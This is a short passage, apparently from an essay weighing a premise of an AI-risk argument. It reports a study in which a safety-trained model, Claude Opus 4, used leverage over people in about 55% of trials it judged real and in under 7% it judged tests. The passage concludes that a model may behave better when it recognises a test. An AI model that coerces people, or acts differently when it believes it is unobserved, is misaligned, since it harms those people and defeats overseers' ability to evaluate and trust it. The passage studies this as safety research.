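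The study bears most directly on the fifth premise, because it tested commercial models that had already been through safety training. One of them, Claude Opus 4, sometimes stated in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It used the leverage in about 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% where it said it was a test. The belief may not have caused the difference, but if it did, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in deployment.
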